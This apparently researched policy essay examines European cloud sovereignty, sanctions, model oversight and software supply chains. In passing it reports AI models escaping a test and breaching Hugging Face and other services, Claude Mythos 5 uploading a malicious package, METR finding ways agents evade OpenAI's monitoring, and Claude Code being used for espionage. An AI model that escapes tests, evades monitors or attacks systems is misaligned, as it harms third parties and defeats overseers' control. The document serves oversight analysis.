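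Microsoft France explained its position on such orders to French senators on 10 June 2025. The official hearing notice, the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), confirms the date and lists Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, among the witnesses. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public buyers. They wanted a guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. Carniaux replied under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee" that, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* also quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

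Carniaux had only declined to promise that a valid order would never succeed, which follows from the CLOUD Act. Some headlines wrongly described this as an admission that the US government could read European data at will.

Microsoft gave a fuller account under oath on 13 May 2026 to an inquiry by the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records its evidence, along with that of Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that the company challenges demands in court and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. She mentioned one case involving a private company in the previous three years. When members of the inquiry pressed her on whether Microsoft must comply once its appeals fail, she did not say yes or no and offered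 a written answer.

Google's representative said more directly that the company obeys judges in every country where it operates. AWS said that it had never given the US government any data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, and that it often could not read its customers' data.

If these accounts are accurate, successful demands for European public data are rare or non-existent. Outsiders cannot fully check the accounts, because American law limits what companies may publish about intelligence orders. Google reports such orders only in ranges, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, said that if the assurances were complete, the American laws would serve no purpose.

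De Bilbao also pointed out that Microsoft cannot supply readable data when only the customer holds the encryption keys. As with the health ministry's letters, this arrangement protects a stored backup better than the files a model is reading.

The third setup could also be exposed to foreign court orders. In 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French host OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to give the Canadian police data stored in Europe. A European host with an American subsidiary could face a similar demand from a US court. The ministry would be safest with a host that does no business in the United States, or with its own machines.

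### Sanctions, from Crimea to The Hague

Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old developer in Crimea, used GitHub to host a personal website and GameHub, a program that brings together games from several online shops. On 24 July 2019 Kashkin announced that GitHub had restricted the account because of US sanctions and that work on GameHub might have to end, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users*. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote on 28 July that US trade law applies to every company that does business in the United States, OnMSFT reported. The same reasoning applies to a European host with American customers.

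TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea* describes an exception under which Kashkin could keep using public repositories for personal, non-commercial purposes. A ministry on the US sanctions list would face tighter restrictions. Under GitHub's current policy, listed parties and certain government officials may lose access wherever they are, and nobody may use the site on their behalf. An account flagged for this reason loses every feature. The ministry's programmers would still have the code, because Git puts a full copy on each of their computers, but they could lose the bug reports and the records of past reviews.

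The United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, though no European ministry. The Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the Court's chief prosecutor, in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, but had never stopped serving the Court itself. De Bilbao repeated under oath in 2026 that Microsoft had not cut off the Court, and added that this was all she could say.

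Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft's denial was about the Court as a whole and the press report was about one person's account. It is unclear from the public statements whether Microsoft or the Court switched off the account. Either way, the prosecutor lost the service because of American sanctions. The Court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from the German state-owned company ZenDiS.

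Google's representative gave clearer evidence in Paris, agreeing that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court who is also under US sanctions, could not open a Gmail account even for private use. AWS avoided the question, saying its customers are mainly businesses.

If Washington sanctioned one ministry official, the agent would probably keep running for everyone else. If it sanctioned the whole ministry, even the third setup might fail. A European host that fears for its American business, or cannot receive the ministry's payments, might end the contract even though no American company supplies the service. Aurélien Taché, a member of the inquiry, said that Guillou had also lost access to means of payment.

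The third setup is also the only one that would be affected if Washington sanctioned Moonshot instead. The ministry would keep its copy of the model, but a host with American customers might refuse to run it. The sanctions would not affect a ministry using an American model.

### Export orders, outages and the software underneath

An export order against the model has the same effect in the first two setups, because the forge's location makes no difference. CADA's assurance levels would not reveal this weakness, since they do not assess the model. Recovery is easier in the second setup, however, because an open-source control program can work with many models. A ministry that has already tested a replacement model could switch within hours.

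European hosting helps least against outages. The agent needs both a forge and a model, so splitting them between suppliers does not make failures rarer, although programmers can keep working by hand when only the model is down. In the third setup, recovery depends on the skill of the ministry's staff and its host. A witness quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of an earlier hearing called a data centre without documentation and trained operators an "empty shell".

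European machines may also run American software. *Synthèse rapport commission d'enquête numérique*, by the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, presents the results of a survey of French ministries and other public bodies. French companies supply 69% of the applications whose failure could threaten public order, public safety or lives, and ministries still mostly host their own systems. Yet these systems depend heavily on Microsoft's operating systems, Oracle's databases and VMware's software for dividing one server into many. CNAS similarly found that national AI projects often replace one foreign dependence with another. If a foreign government objects, downloaded copies of such software keep working, but their updates may stop.

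The French gendarmerie, a police force with military status, shows that even this layer can be replaced. It turned to open-source software in the early 2000s, and fewer than 2% of its workstations now have Microsoft Office.

### Clouds built to survive a cut-off

American companies offer Europeans an intermediate option, in which European staff run American cloud software with some separation from the company that makes it. The ministry could host its forge, workspace and test runners this way.

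The separation is strictest at S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's technology in France. Google owns about 5% of it and has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Google puts its updates on a quarantine server, and Thales alone decides whether to install them. Bleu, a similar venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software, but Microsoft owns no shares in it. By contrast, Amazon still owns the European cloud that AWS launched in January 2026, but the staff are in Europe and have a copy of all the source code.

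Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if the updates stop, and AWS promises its European customers 12 months' notice before it withdraws a service. Thales's promise is stronger because Thales could keep it without Google's cooperation. AWS would have to keep its promise against an order from its home government, and the June order against Claude took effect within hours. AWS told the inquiry that a Dutch justice ministry study had judged the events that could interrupt its European cloud improbable. The study was published in February 2026, four months before the June order, though that order concerned models rather than clouds.

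A cloud without updates keeps running but becomes easier to attack. Chatelain cited an estimate by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and said other experts had told her 24 hours. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, answered that an attack usually has to succeed at many small steps, so defenders can block it at another step, and that serious risk would build up over half-years rather than days. Limantour is probably right about an isolated system with good defences. A coding agent is harder to isolate because it downloads outside components all day, so the ministry should use the 12 months to move rather than count on a year of normal service.

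### Project Greenhouse

Moving to European machines still leaves the ministry with a model that someone else trained. Project Greenhouse, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, is an attempt to remove that dependence for agentic search, in which a model searches, reads the results and searches again until it can answer. Lin and colleagues have so far built one component, a reranker called Gaggle with 3.29 billion parameters. A keyword search first finds 100 documents. Gaggle scores how well each matches the query, and the system sorts them by score.

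Researchers usually build a reranker by adapting another organisation's open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen. The Waterloo team instead trained its own model from scratch, first on 287 billion tokens of public text and then on public examples of queries with relevant documents. The first stage took about 1,600 chip-hours on a server with eight Nvidia H100s, or a little over eight days. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $5,000.

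The chips were still American, and so was some of the data, including Microsoft's MS MARCO collection of search queries. The team also used nanochat, free training software by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Nobody can withdraw data and software that the team has already copied, so of these dependencies, only losing access to the chips could stop its future work.

Gaggle performed well. Lin and colleagues measured how close to the top of the first ten results each system placed the relevant documents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

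| System | Five TREC test sets | Seven BEIR collections |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 4 billion parameters | 0.615 | 0.541 |
| Gaggle | 0.641 | 0.547 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.653 | 0.572 |
| Perfect sorting of the same 100 documents | 0.789 | 0.735 |

Gaggle's averages varied by only about 0.001 across repeated training runs, so its small deficit against GPT-6.1 Sol is probably real. The comparison also favors Gaggle, because the OpenAI model had no special training for the task and used minimal reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher on three of the four BEIR collections least like Gaggle's training data.

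A component like this could help the ministry's agent choose which files and documents to read. It cannot write the code, so the ministry would still need someone else's general-purpose model.

### Drills and court rulings

A ministry could test how independent its agent is by cutting off its suppliers. It would revoke its own access to the American model without warning its programmers and measure how long they took to resume work with a substitute. In other tests, it would block GitHub and the American package registries, restore the forge from a backup, or run for a month without outside updates. Publishing the recovery times and a list of what broke would let other governments compare setups, though the ministry would have to withhold details of unrepaired flaws.

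Exit plans that nobody practises are weak evidence that a customer can leave its host. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019, intending to keep it there for two years. Six years later the state had still not carried out its plan to leave, according to the Sénat's inquiry summary, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. The platform chose the French host Scaleway only in 2026, as a witness noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

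Only a court case, not a drill, can show whether a legal separation would hold. A US court would have to order an American parent company to produce data from a cloud that its European staff control, and those staff would have to refuse. The best-known earlier case, over data on a Microsoft server in Ireland, ended without a final answer when the Supreme Court dropped it in 2018 because the CLOUD Act had changed the law. A new case would test AWS's European cloud more severely than S3NS, because Amazon can dismiss the managers of a company it owns. European buyers would have much better grounds for trusting such clouds if the judge accepted that Amazon could not obtain the data, whereas fining Amazon until it produced the data would show that European staff and servers are not enough while the owner is American.

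## Does fragmentation help or hinder the testing, monitoring and recall of models?

European cloud staff who could refuse an American court's demand for customer data could also refuse a request from the company that developed the model they run. The developer may want that data to find out whether a customer is using the model to hack other people's systems. Keeping the data out of foreign hands can therefore protect a ministry from surveillance, but it can also hide misuse from the engineers most likely to recognise it.

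How much fragmentation matters depends on the task. Overseers test a model before release, monitor how people use it, report incidents and, if necessary, withdraw it. The table shows who can do each of these under three kinds of hosting.

| Task | Closed model on the developer's own service | Closed model in a foreign sovereign cloud | Open weights on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer chooses the testers, and its government may object | The same, but the cloud operator can test again before offering the model | The developer chooses the testers until it publishes the weights; then anyone can test |
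| Watching use | The developer sees requests from all its customers | The operator sees requests; the developer sees what the contract allows | Only the user sees them |
| Reporting incidents | The developer can report a pattern across many customers | The operator and the developer each hold part of the record | Only the user or the victim can report |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can do it within hours | The operator has to act or let the developer act | Nobody can; a hub can only stop new downloads |

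Contracts can change some of this. For example, a sovereign cloud provider could agree to warn the developer about suspicious accounts. But a developer cannot use a contract to recall weights that anyone may download.

People who think fragmentation hinders oversight rely on three claims: a few large hosts detect more misuse than many small ones, evaluators need access that rival governments are reluctant to give, and one developer can recall a model everywhere at once.

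### Do a few large hosts see more misuse?

The best evidence for this is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The attackers built a control program around Claude Code and split their work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent looked for weaknesses, collected login credentials, moved through the victims' networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. People stepped in at only a few decision points. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

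Anthropic could connect the attacks because all the requests passed through its service, at times several per second, whereas each victim could at most have seen the attack on itself. Anthropic says it spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying victims and working with the authorities.

Several hosts, each seeing only some of the attacks, might have missed the connection. Suppose a host investigates a group of accounts only after they have attacked ten organisations. If all the accounts were on one host, it would investigate a campaign against thirty organisations. If the attackers divided those targets evenly between five hosts that shared no information, each host would see attacks on only six, and none would investigate.

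However, this one success does not show how often monitoring catches such campaigns, because Anthropic cannot count the ones it never noticed, and it stopped this campaign only after a few intrusions had succeeded. The model's unreliable output also hindered the attackers. It contained exaggerated findings and some invented results, so they had to check it by hand.

A sovereign cloud is designed to keep a model's developer from seeing much of how customers use the model. Ordinary clouds already do this to some extent. Amazon has promised customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that those companies do not see their requests. The cloud operator can look for misuse itself, but it knows the model less well than the developer does and sees only its own customers. The loss of oversight is small for a cloud that serves only ministries and hospitals, because a spy would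 struggle to open an account there, but larger for one that accepts any customer with a credit card. Operators could make up for part of this loss by exchanging details of banned accounts without sharing what customers wrote.

When open-weight models run on private machines, there is no outside host to monitor them, so the victims have to detect attacks themselves. They have some chance of doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, but attacks by later models may be harder to notice.

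### Do evaluators get the access they need?

Testing only the finished model just before release misses a great deal. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its uses. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deception, cites the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models caused during development. An evaluator who received only the final version would have come too late. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the example supports it.

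Evaluators therefore need the developer's cooperation, whichever cloud later runs the model. Their findings about the model itself remain useful elsewhere, since the same weights behave much the same way in Frankfurt as in Virginia. Findings about filters and monitors do not carry over if the Frankfurt operator uses different ones, so each additional host with its own controls adds another set to test.

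Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking permission. They can study its internal computations, remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and repeat each other's experiments. Users of a hosted model can't always be sure which model they are testing. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it passed requests on certain sensitive subjects to an older model. Users were told about the switch except in cases of suspected distillation. Researchers protested, and Anthropic made those switches visible two days after the release. A laboratory with its own copy of a model knows which model it is testing, but it can't learn from the weights how the developer uses or monitors the model internally.

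Testing an open model is also most useful before the developer publishes the weights, because afterwards a bad result cannot limit who gets them. Moonshot allowed time for this by first offering Kimi K3 as a remote service. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment four days before Moonshot's promised date for the weights, but they had no power to delay the release. A required minimum interval between launching the service and publishing the weights would make better use of that time.

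Rivalry between producer states makes deeper inspection much harder. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that many Chinese experts distrust joint testing. Checking a frontier model thoroughly can require its training data, weights and code. Some of these experts consider such access unacceptable because they fear an American evaluator would be gathering intelligence. Yet they also recognise that a promise based only on a model's visible answers is hard to verify. American participants have suggested starting with matters that reveal less, such as common testing methods, biosecurity assessments and rules for what agents may do.

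This distrust would exist even if everyone used the same clouds. Fragmentation adds to it when governments respond by banning each other's models, because developers then have less reason to satisfy foreign evaluators.

### Can anyone recall the model?

A developer can recall a model quickly when no one else runs it. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline on the evening it received the June order. A developer could also take a model offline on its own initiative, for example if it discovered that the model was secretly sabotaging users' code.

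When a model runs on a sovereign cloud, whoever decides to recall it must rely on a second organisation to shut it down. CADA's level 2 rule against remote shutdown features is a reasonable protection against foreign pressure, but it also delays legitimate recalls. Safety improvements could arrive late too. S3NS holds back Google's updates for inspection. An operator that did the same with AI safeguards would have kept running Fable without Anthropic's new classifier until its own staff had checked the classifier.

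The operator and the developer could agree in advance on the emergencies in which the operator must suspend the model within an hour, and let a European authority decide disputed cases afterwards. That would preserve most of the speed without giving the US government the power to suspend the model.

Nothing similar is possible for open weights, so proposals focus on distribution. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) suggests that a neutral standards body set tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would certify models that passed, and the United States would bar cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting uncertified foreign open models. This could keep a dangerous model out of most American companies' products. It would not affect ModelScope in China or copies already downloaded, so MacCarthy hopes China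 will adopt a similar system.

MacCarthy also reported in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Any such policy did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Developers can also lose the ability to recall a closed model if someone steals its weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, Britain's testing institute, told The Guardian that the leading companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A sovereign cloud would add another place from which to steal the weights, which gives developers a good reason to refuse to host closed models in more countries.

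Incident reporting follows the same pattern as recall. A developer that serves millions of customers can report that several of them suffered the same failure, while a hospital running its own model may not know that anyone else has had the problem. The law can place the duty to report on developers or on operators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to Butcher, the British government plans to tighten the requirement for operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The British approach suits open weights better, because the operator knows about the incident wherever the model came from. Neither rule requires authorities to share these reports with other countries.

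### The case for more than one overseer

Supporters of a more divided system reply that a central overseer can be wrong, or can use safety powers for other purposes. The Stimson Center makes this argument against tight restrictions on access. Like other critics of the June order, it warns that governments can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies. It also expects restrictions to concentrate control of AI in a few companies and agencies, and prefers a strategy that spreads control and strengthens defences. It accepts that temporarily limiting access to the first Mythos model may have been right.

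A second government's evaluators partly protect against this danger. Staff at the American testing centre, CAISI, have reportedly been asked to brief a White House office informally, so a finding from London or Brussels would be useful even if it only confirmed their own. Independent tests also help technically. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method changed the results, which an institute working alone might not have noticed.

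However, the benefit to testing comes from funding skilled people and giving them access to models. Moving data centres to Europe does not create European evaluators. Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes in the world while depending on American clouds and models, and a country could build a sovereign cloud yet employ nobody who can test what runs in it. Hosting helps mainly when it gives evaluators a copy of a model that no foreign government can take away, which today usually means open weights.

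Adding hosts also doesn't necessarily give more governments a say in whether a model is released. An American developer needs only the US government's tolerance to release a closed model, however many European clouds would like to run it. If Europe or a coalition of middle powers trained its own frontier model, several governments would have a say over the technology as a whole, but each could still release its own model against the others' advice. That protects against one government withholding a useful model but increases the chance that at least one allows a dangerous one.

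### Nationality rules and foreign evaluators

Export law restricts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they make a model safer. According to Mayer Brown, the letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only for Mythos 5. Under the order, a safety researcher on a work visa in San Francisco therefore still needed a licence to use Fable, the model whose safeguards had caused the alarm, until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Anthropic may have had enough American engineers to repair Fable, but a smaller developer might not.

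The order also applied to foreign evaluators, including AISI. By 15 June the British government was lobbying the White House for an exemption, but without success (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

Britain's access came under pressure again in September, this time without an export order. The White House wanted the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. According to Butcher, one model that Anthropic restricted was Claude Mythos 5.1.

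Butcher calls the instruction an order, while The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a request. A request has no legal force, but Anthropic had good reason to take one seriously three months after the June letter. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied for access.

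The US government could reasonably want to see an American model first, especially if the model might reveal flaws in American systems. That would justify the two governments testing in sequence or jointly, but not leaving out an experienced ally, because AISI might find a fault that the Americans miss in time for the companies to correct it before release.

The US government could agree in advance which allied organisations would keep access during a restriction, and include foreign testing institutes among them. Vetting individuals would also address the risk of leaks more directly than restricting access by nationality, since Americans can leak models too. OpenAI already vets its outside evaluators on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

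### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private organisations now have deeper access to some models than most governments do. Two companies have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices. These arrangements depend on contracts and a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use company equipment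 and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require some redactions.

METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. METR's willingness to publish this suggests that it was not merely trying to please Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other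 developers advance faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check its reasoning.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with a different task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

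Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the non-profit's access to OpenAI's models. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the staff's work. It also approves the staff involved, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. A full version of its report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

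Apollo Research will have more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

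Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

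A foreign government gains less from these assessments than the companies do. It receives the public reports, but the confidential evidence stays with the developer. It also learns little about how a sovereign cloud would monitor the same model. In October, METR reported several ways an agent could evade OpenAI's internal monitoring. A European operator would have to test its own monitoring in the same way.

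### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU can rely less on contracts and Washington's goodwill because its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

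Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds deadlines for incident reports. Developers who follow it should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

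The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also request access to the model and its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree, as September's dispute showed.

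The EU's leverage depends on developers wanting to sell in its market. A developer that refused an inspection could stop selling in Europe, and the Commission could not inspect a model that had never been offered there. The US government could also use export controls to forbid a company from giving the Commission the access it demanded. The company would then face contradictory orders, much as a cloud provider can under the CLOUD Act, and might find it easiest to leave the European market.

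Moonshot's models probably fall under the same rules. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 104 billion active parameters, would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore order Moonshot to test the model properly or stop offering it in Europe. But it could not remove the copy from a ministry's own server, which is why open weights are attractive as insurance.

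### Measuring detection and recall

The dispute over monitoring rests on very few observations, most of them from developers. A fair comparison would stage the same misuse on different kinds of hosting. Testers could build a dummy network of thirty organisations and attack it in turn through the developer's service, a sovereign cloud running the same closed model, and an open-weight model on a commercial host. In a final round, they would run the open-weight model privately, so that only the dummy network's defenders could notice the attack. The hosts' managers would have to consent, but the analysts on duty should not know the date of the test.

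The testers would record how many campaigns each host detected, how long detection took, and how many innocent customers the host blocked. To distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, they would need about 80 campaigns per type of host. They could then repeat the experiment with the attack divided between several hosts, first without the hosts exchanging warnings and then with them doing so. If exchanging details of banned accounts restored most of the lost detections, the objection to European hosting would be much weaker. Otherwise, governments would have to weigh the privacy of a sovereign cloud against the attacks that would go undetected.

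Recall is easier to test. A developer and its sovereign-cloud partners could agree on a harmless signal, send it without notice, and time how long each site took to stop answering requests.

The useful figure for evaluators would be the number of serious faults that a foreign institute found but the developer and its home government missed. AISI and CAISI could count these for the models both have tested by comparing their confidential reports, and could publish the number without describing the faults.

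## Does fragmentation make code and model supply chains safer?

Evaluators test the copy of a model that the developer gives them. A ministry that uses the model runs a copy it downloads, which someone may have altered along the way. The code around the model carries the same risk. Attackers often target software suppliers rather than users, because one altered component can reach thousands of organisations. Spreading code and models over more hosts limits the damage from any one break-in, but it also gives attackers more places to break into.

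### One large host or many small ones

Suppose ten governments keep their code on one forge that has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. If they move to ten separate forges with the same 5% risk, each government's own risk stays the same, and a single break-in no longer exposes all ten. But the chance that at least one forge is broken into rises to 40%. Governments reuse each other's programs, and a tax office whose software contains components from all ten forges would face that 40% risk. If the smaller forges had fewer security staff and a 10% risk each, the tax office's risk would be 65%.

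The calculation assumes that the break-ins are independent. If all ten forges ran Forgejo, a flaw in Forgejo would expose them all, and each would stay exposed until its own administrators installed the fix.

Large hosts have security problems too. In May 2026 GitHub discovered that intruders had broken into its internal repositories. According to the security company Sophos, a group called TeamPCP offered the stolen data for sale, and GitHub replaced its critical credentials on the day it detected the breach. GitHub's size also attracts mass attacks. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported in November that attackers had used 4,837 stolen accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a separate campaign the same month.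 These numbers do not show that GitHub is less secure than Codeberg, because GitHub has far more projects and more researchers looking for attacks on them.

### The Miasma worm

A worm called Miasma spread through GitHub projects in June 2026. It stole login credentials from a developer's computer and used them to copy itself into every project the developer was allowed to change. According to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, another developer only had to download an infected project and open it in an AI coding agent for the worm to run again.

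Red Hat, an American software company, was an early victim. Its *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to 29 May, when intruders used a malicious code editor extension to take over a GitHub account. They put the worm into 32 npm packages. Red Hat disclosed the attack on 1 June, cancelled the stolen credentials and removed the packages. It found that none of its products contained the infected packages.

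On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, and outside researchers reported that GitHub had contained the worm within 105 seconds. Several independent hosts would have had to warn each other before they could all act. But the shutdown also affected people the worm had not reached. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that other organisations' automated processes failed because they relied on a tool in one of the disabled repositories.

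Smaller projects got much less help. In *Miasma Worm*, the security company SafeDep reports rechecking 123 infected repositories six days after it published a list of them. It found 86 still infected and 21 clean. GitHub or the owners had taken the other 16 offline or made them private. Most of the clean ones belonged to owners with security teams. The rest included student coursework and a Nigerian bank's website. Some owners had removed the worm from the main version of their code but missed it in side branches, the parallel versions where developers prepare changes. SafeDep found the infections with a simple automated search, which GitHub could have run too. A central host can respond quickly, but users benefit only if it does so for small projects too.

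Spreading projects across more hosts would have helped somewhat. The worm spread with GitHub credentials, so it could not directly reach a project on a separate Forgejo server. But the programmers who use that server also install npm packages, and an attacker could adapt the worm to steal Forgejo credentials from their computers. Short-lived credentials that give access to only one project would limit the damage on any host. One stolen credential, created in January, still worked in June, even though its owner had replaced other credentials and rebuilt both laptops in May.

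### AI models that attacked real services

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and breached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it used AI to detect and analyse the attack, and found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models or datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement and disclosed the breach without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later.

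Hugging Face could secure its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop its models and trace where else they had been. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had broken into four accounts on four public services, and that another company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. Having several hosts therefore did not stop the models, which moved between them. A smaller host might have had less to steal but taken longer to notice the intrusion. Willison argues that the incident shows how unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure. This is a particular concern for a European hub that could lose its best defensive model through an American export order.

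Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The operator of a public repository can delete such a package, but not the copies that users have already downloaded. A second repository would not have prevented the upload, because the error was in the test environment. Inspecting new packages before anyone can install them would be more useful, wherever the repository is hosted.

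### How flawed models spread

Removing a flawed model is harder than deleting one package, because developers build other models from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studies how widely this happens, starting with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged by January 2026. Many had a flaw in their file format. Some older formats can hold program instructions as well as model weights, so loading the file may run an attacker's code. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only the weights and basic descriptions of them.

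The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also used Hugging Face's records to find apps on the site that used a flagged model, and models that developers had made by fine-tuning one (training it further).

| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
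| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 new models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

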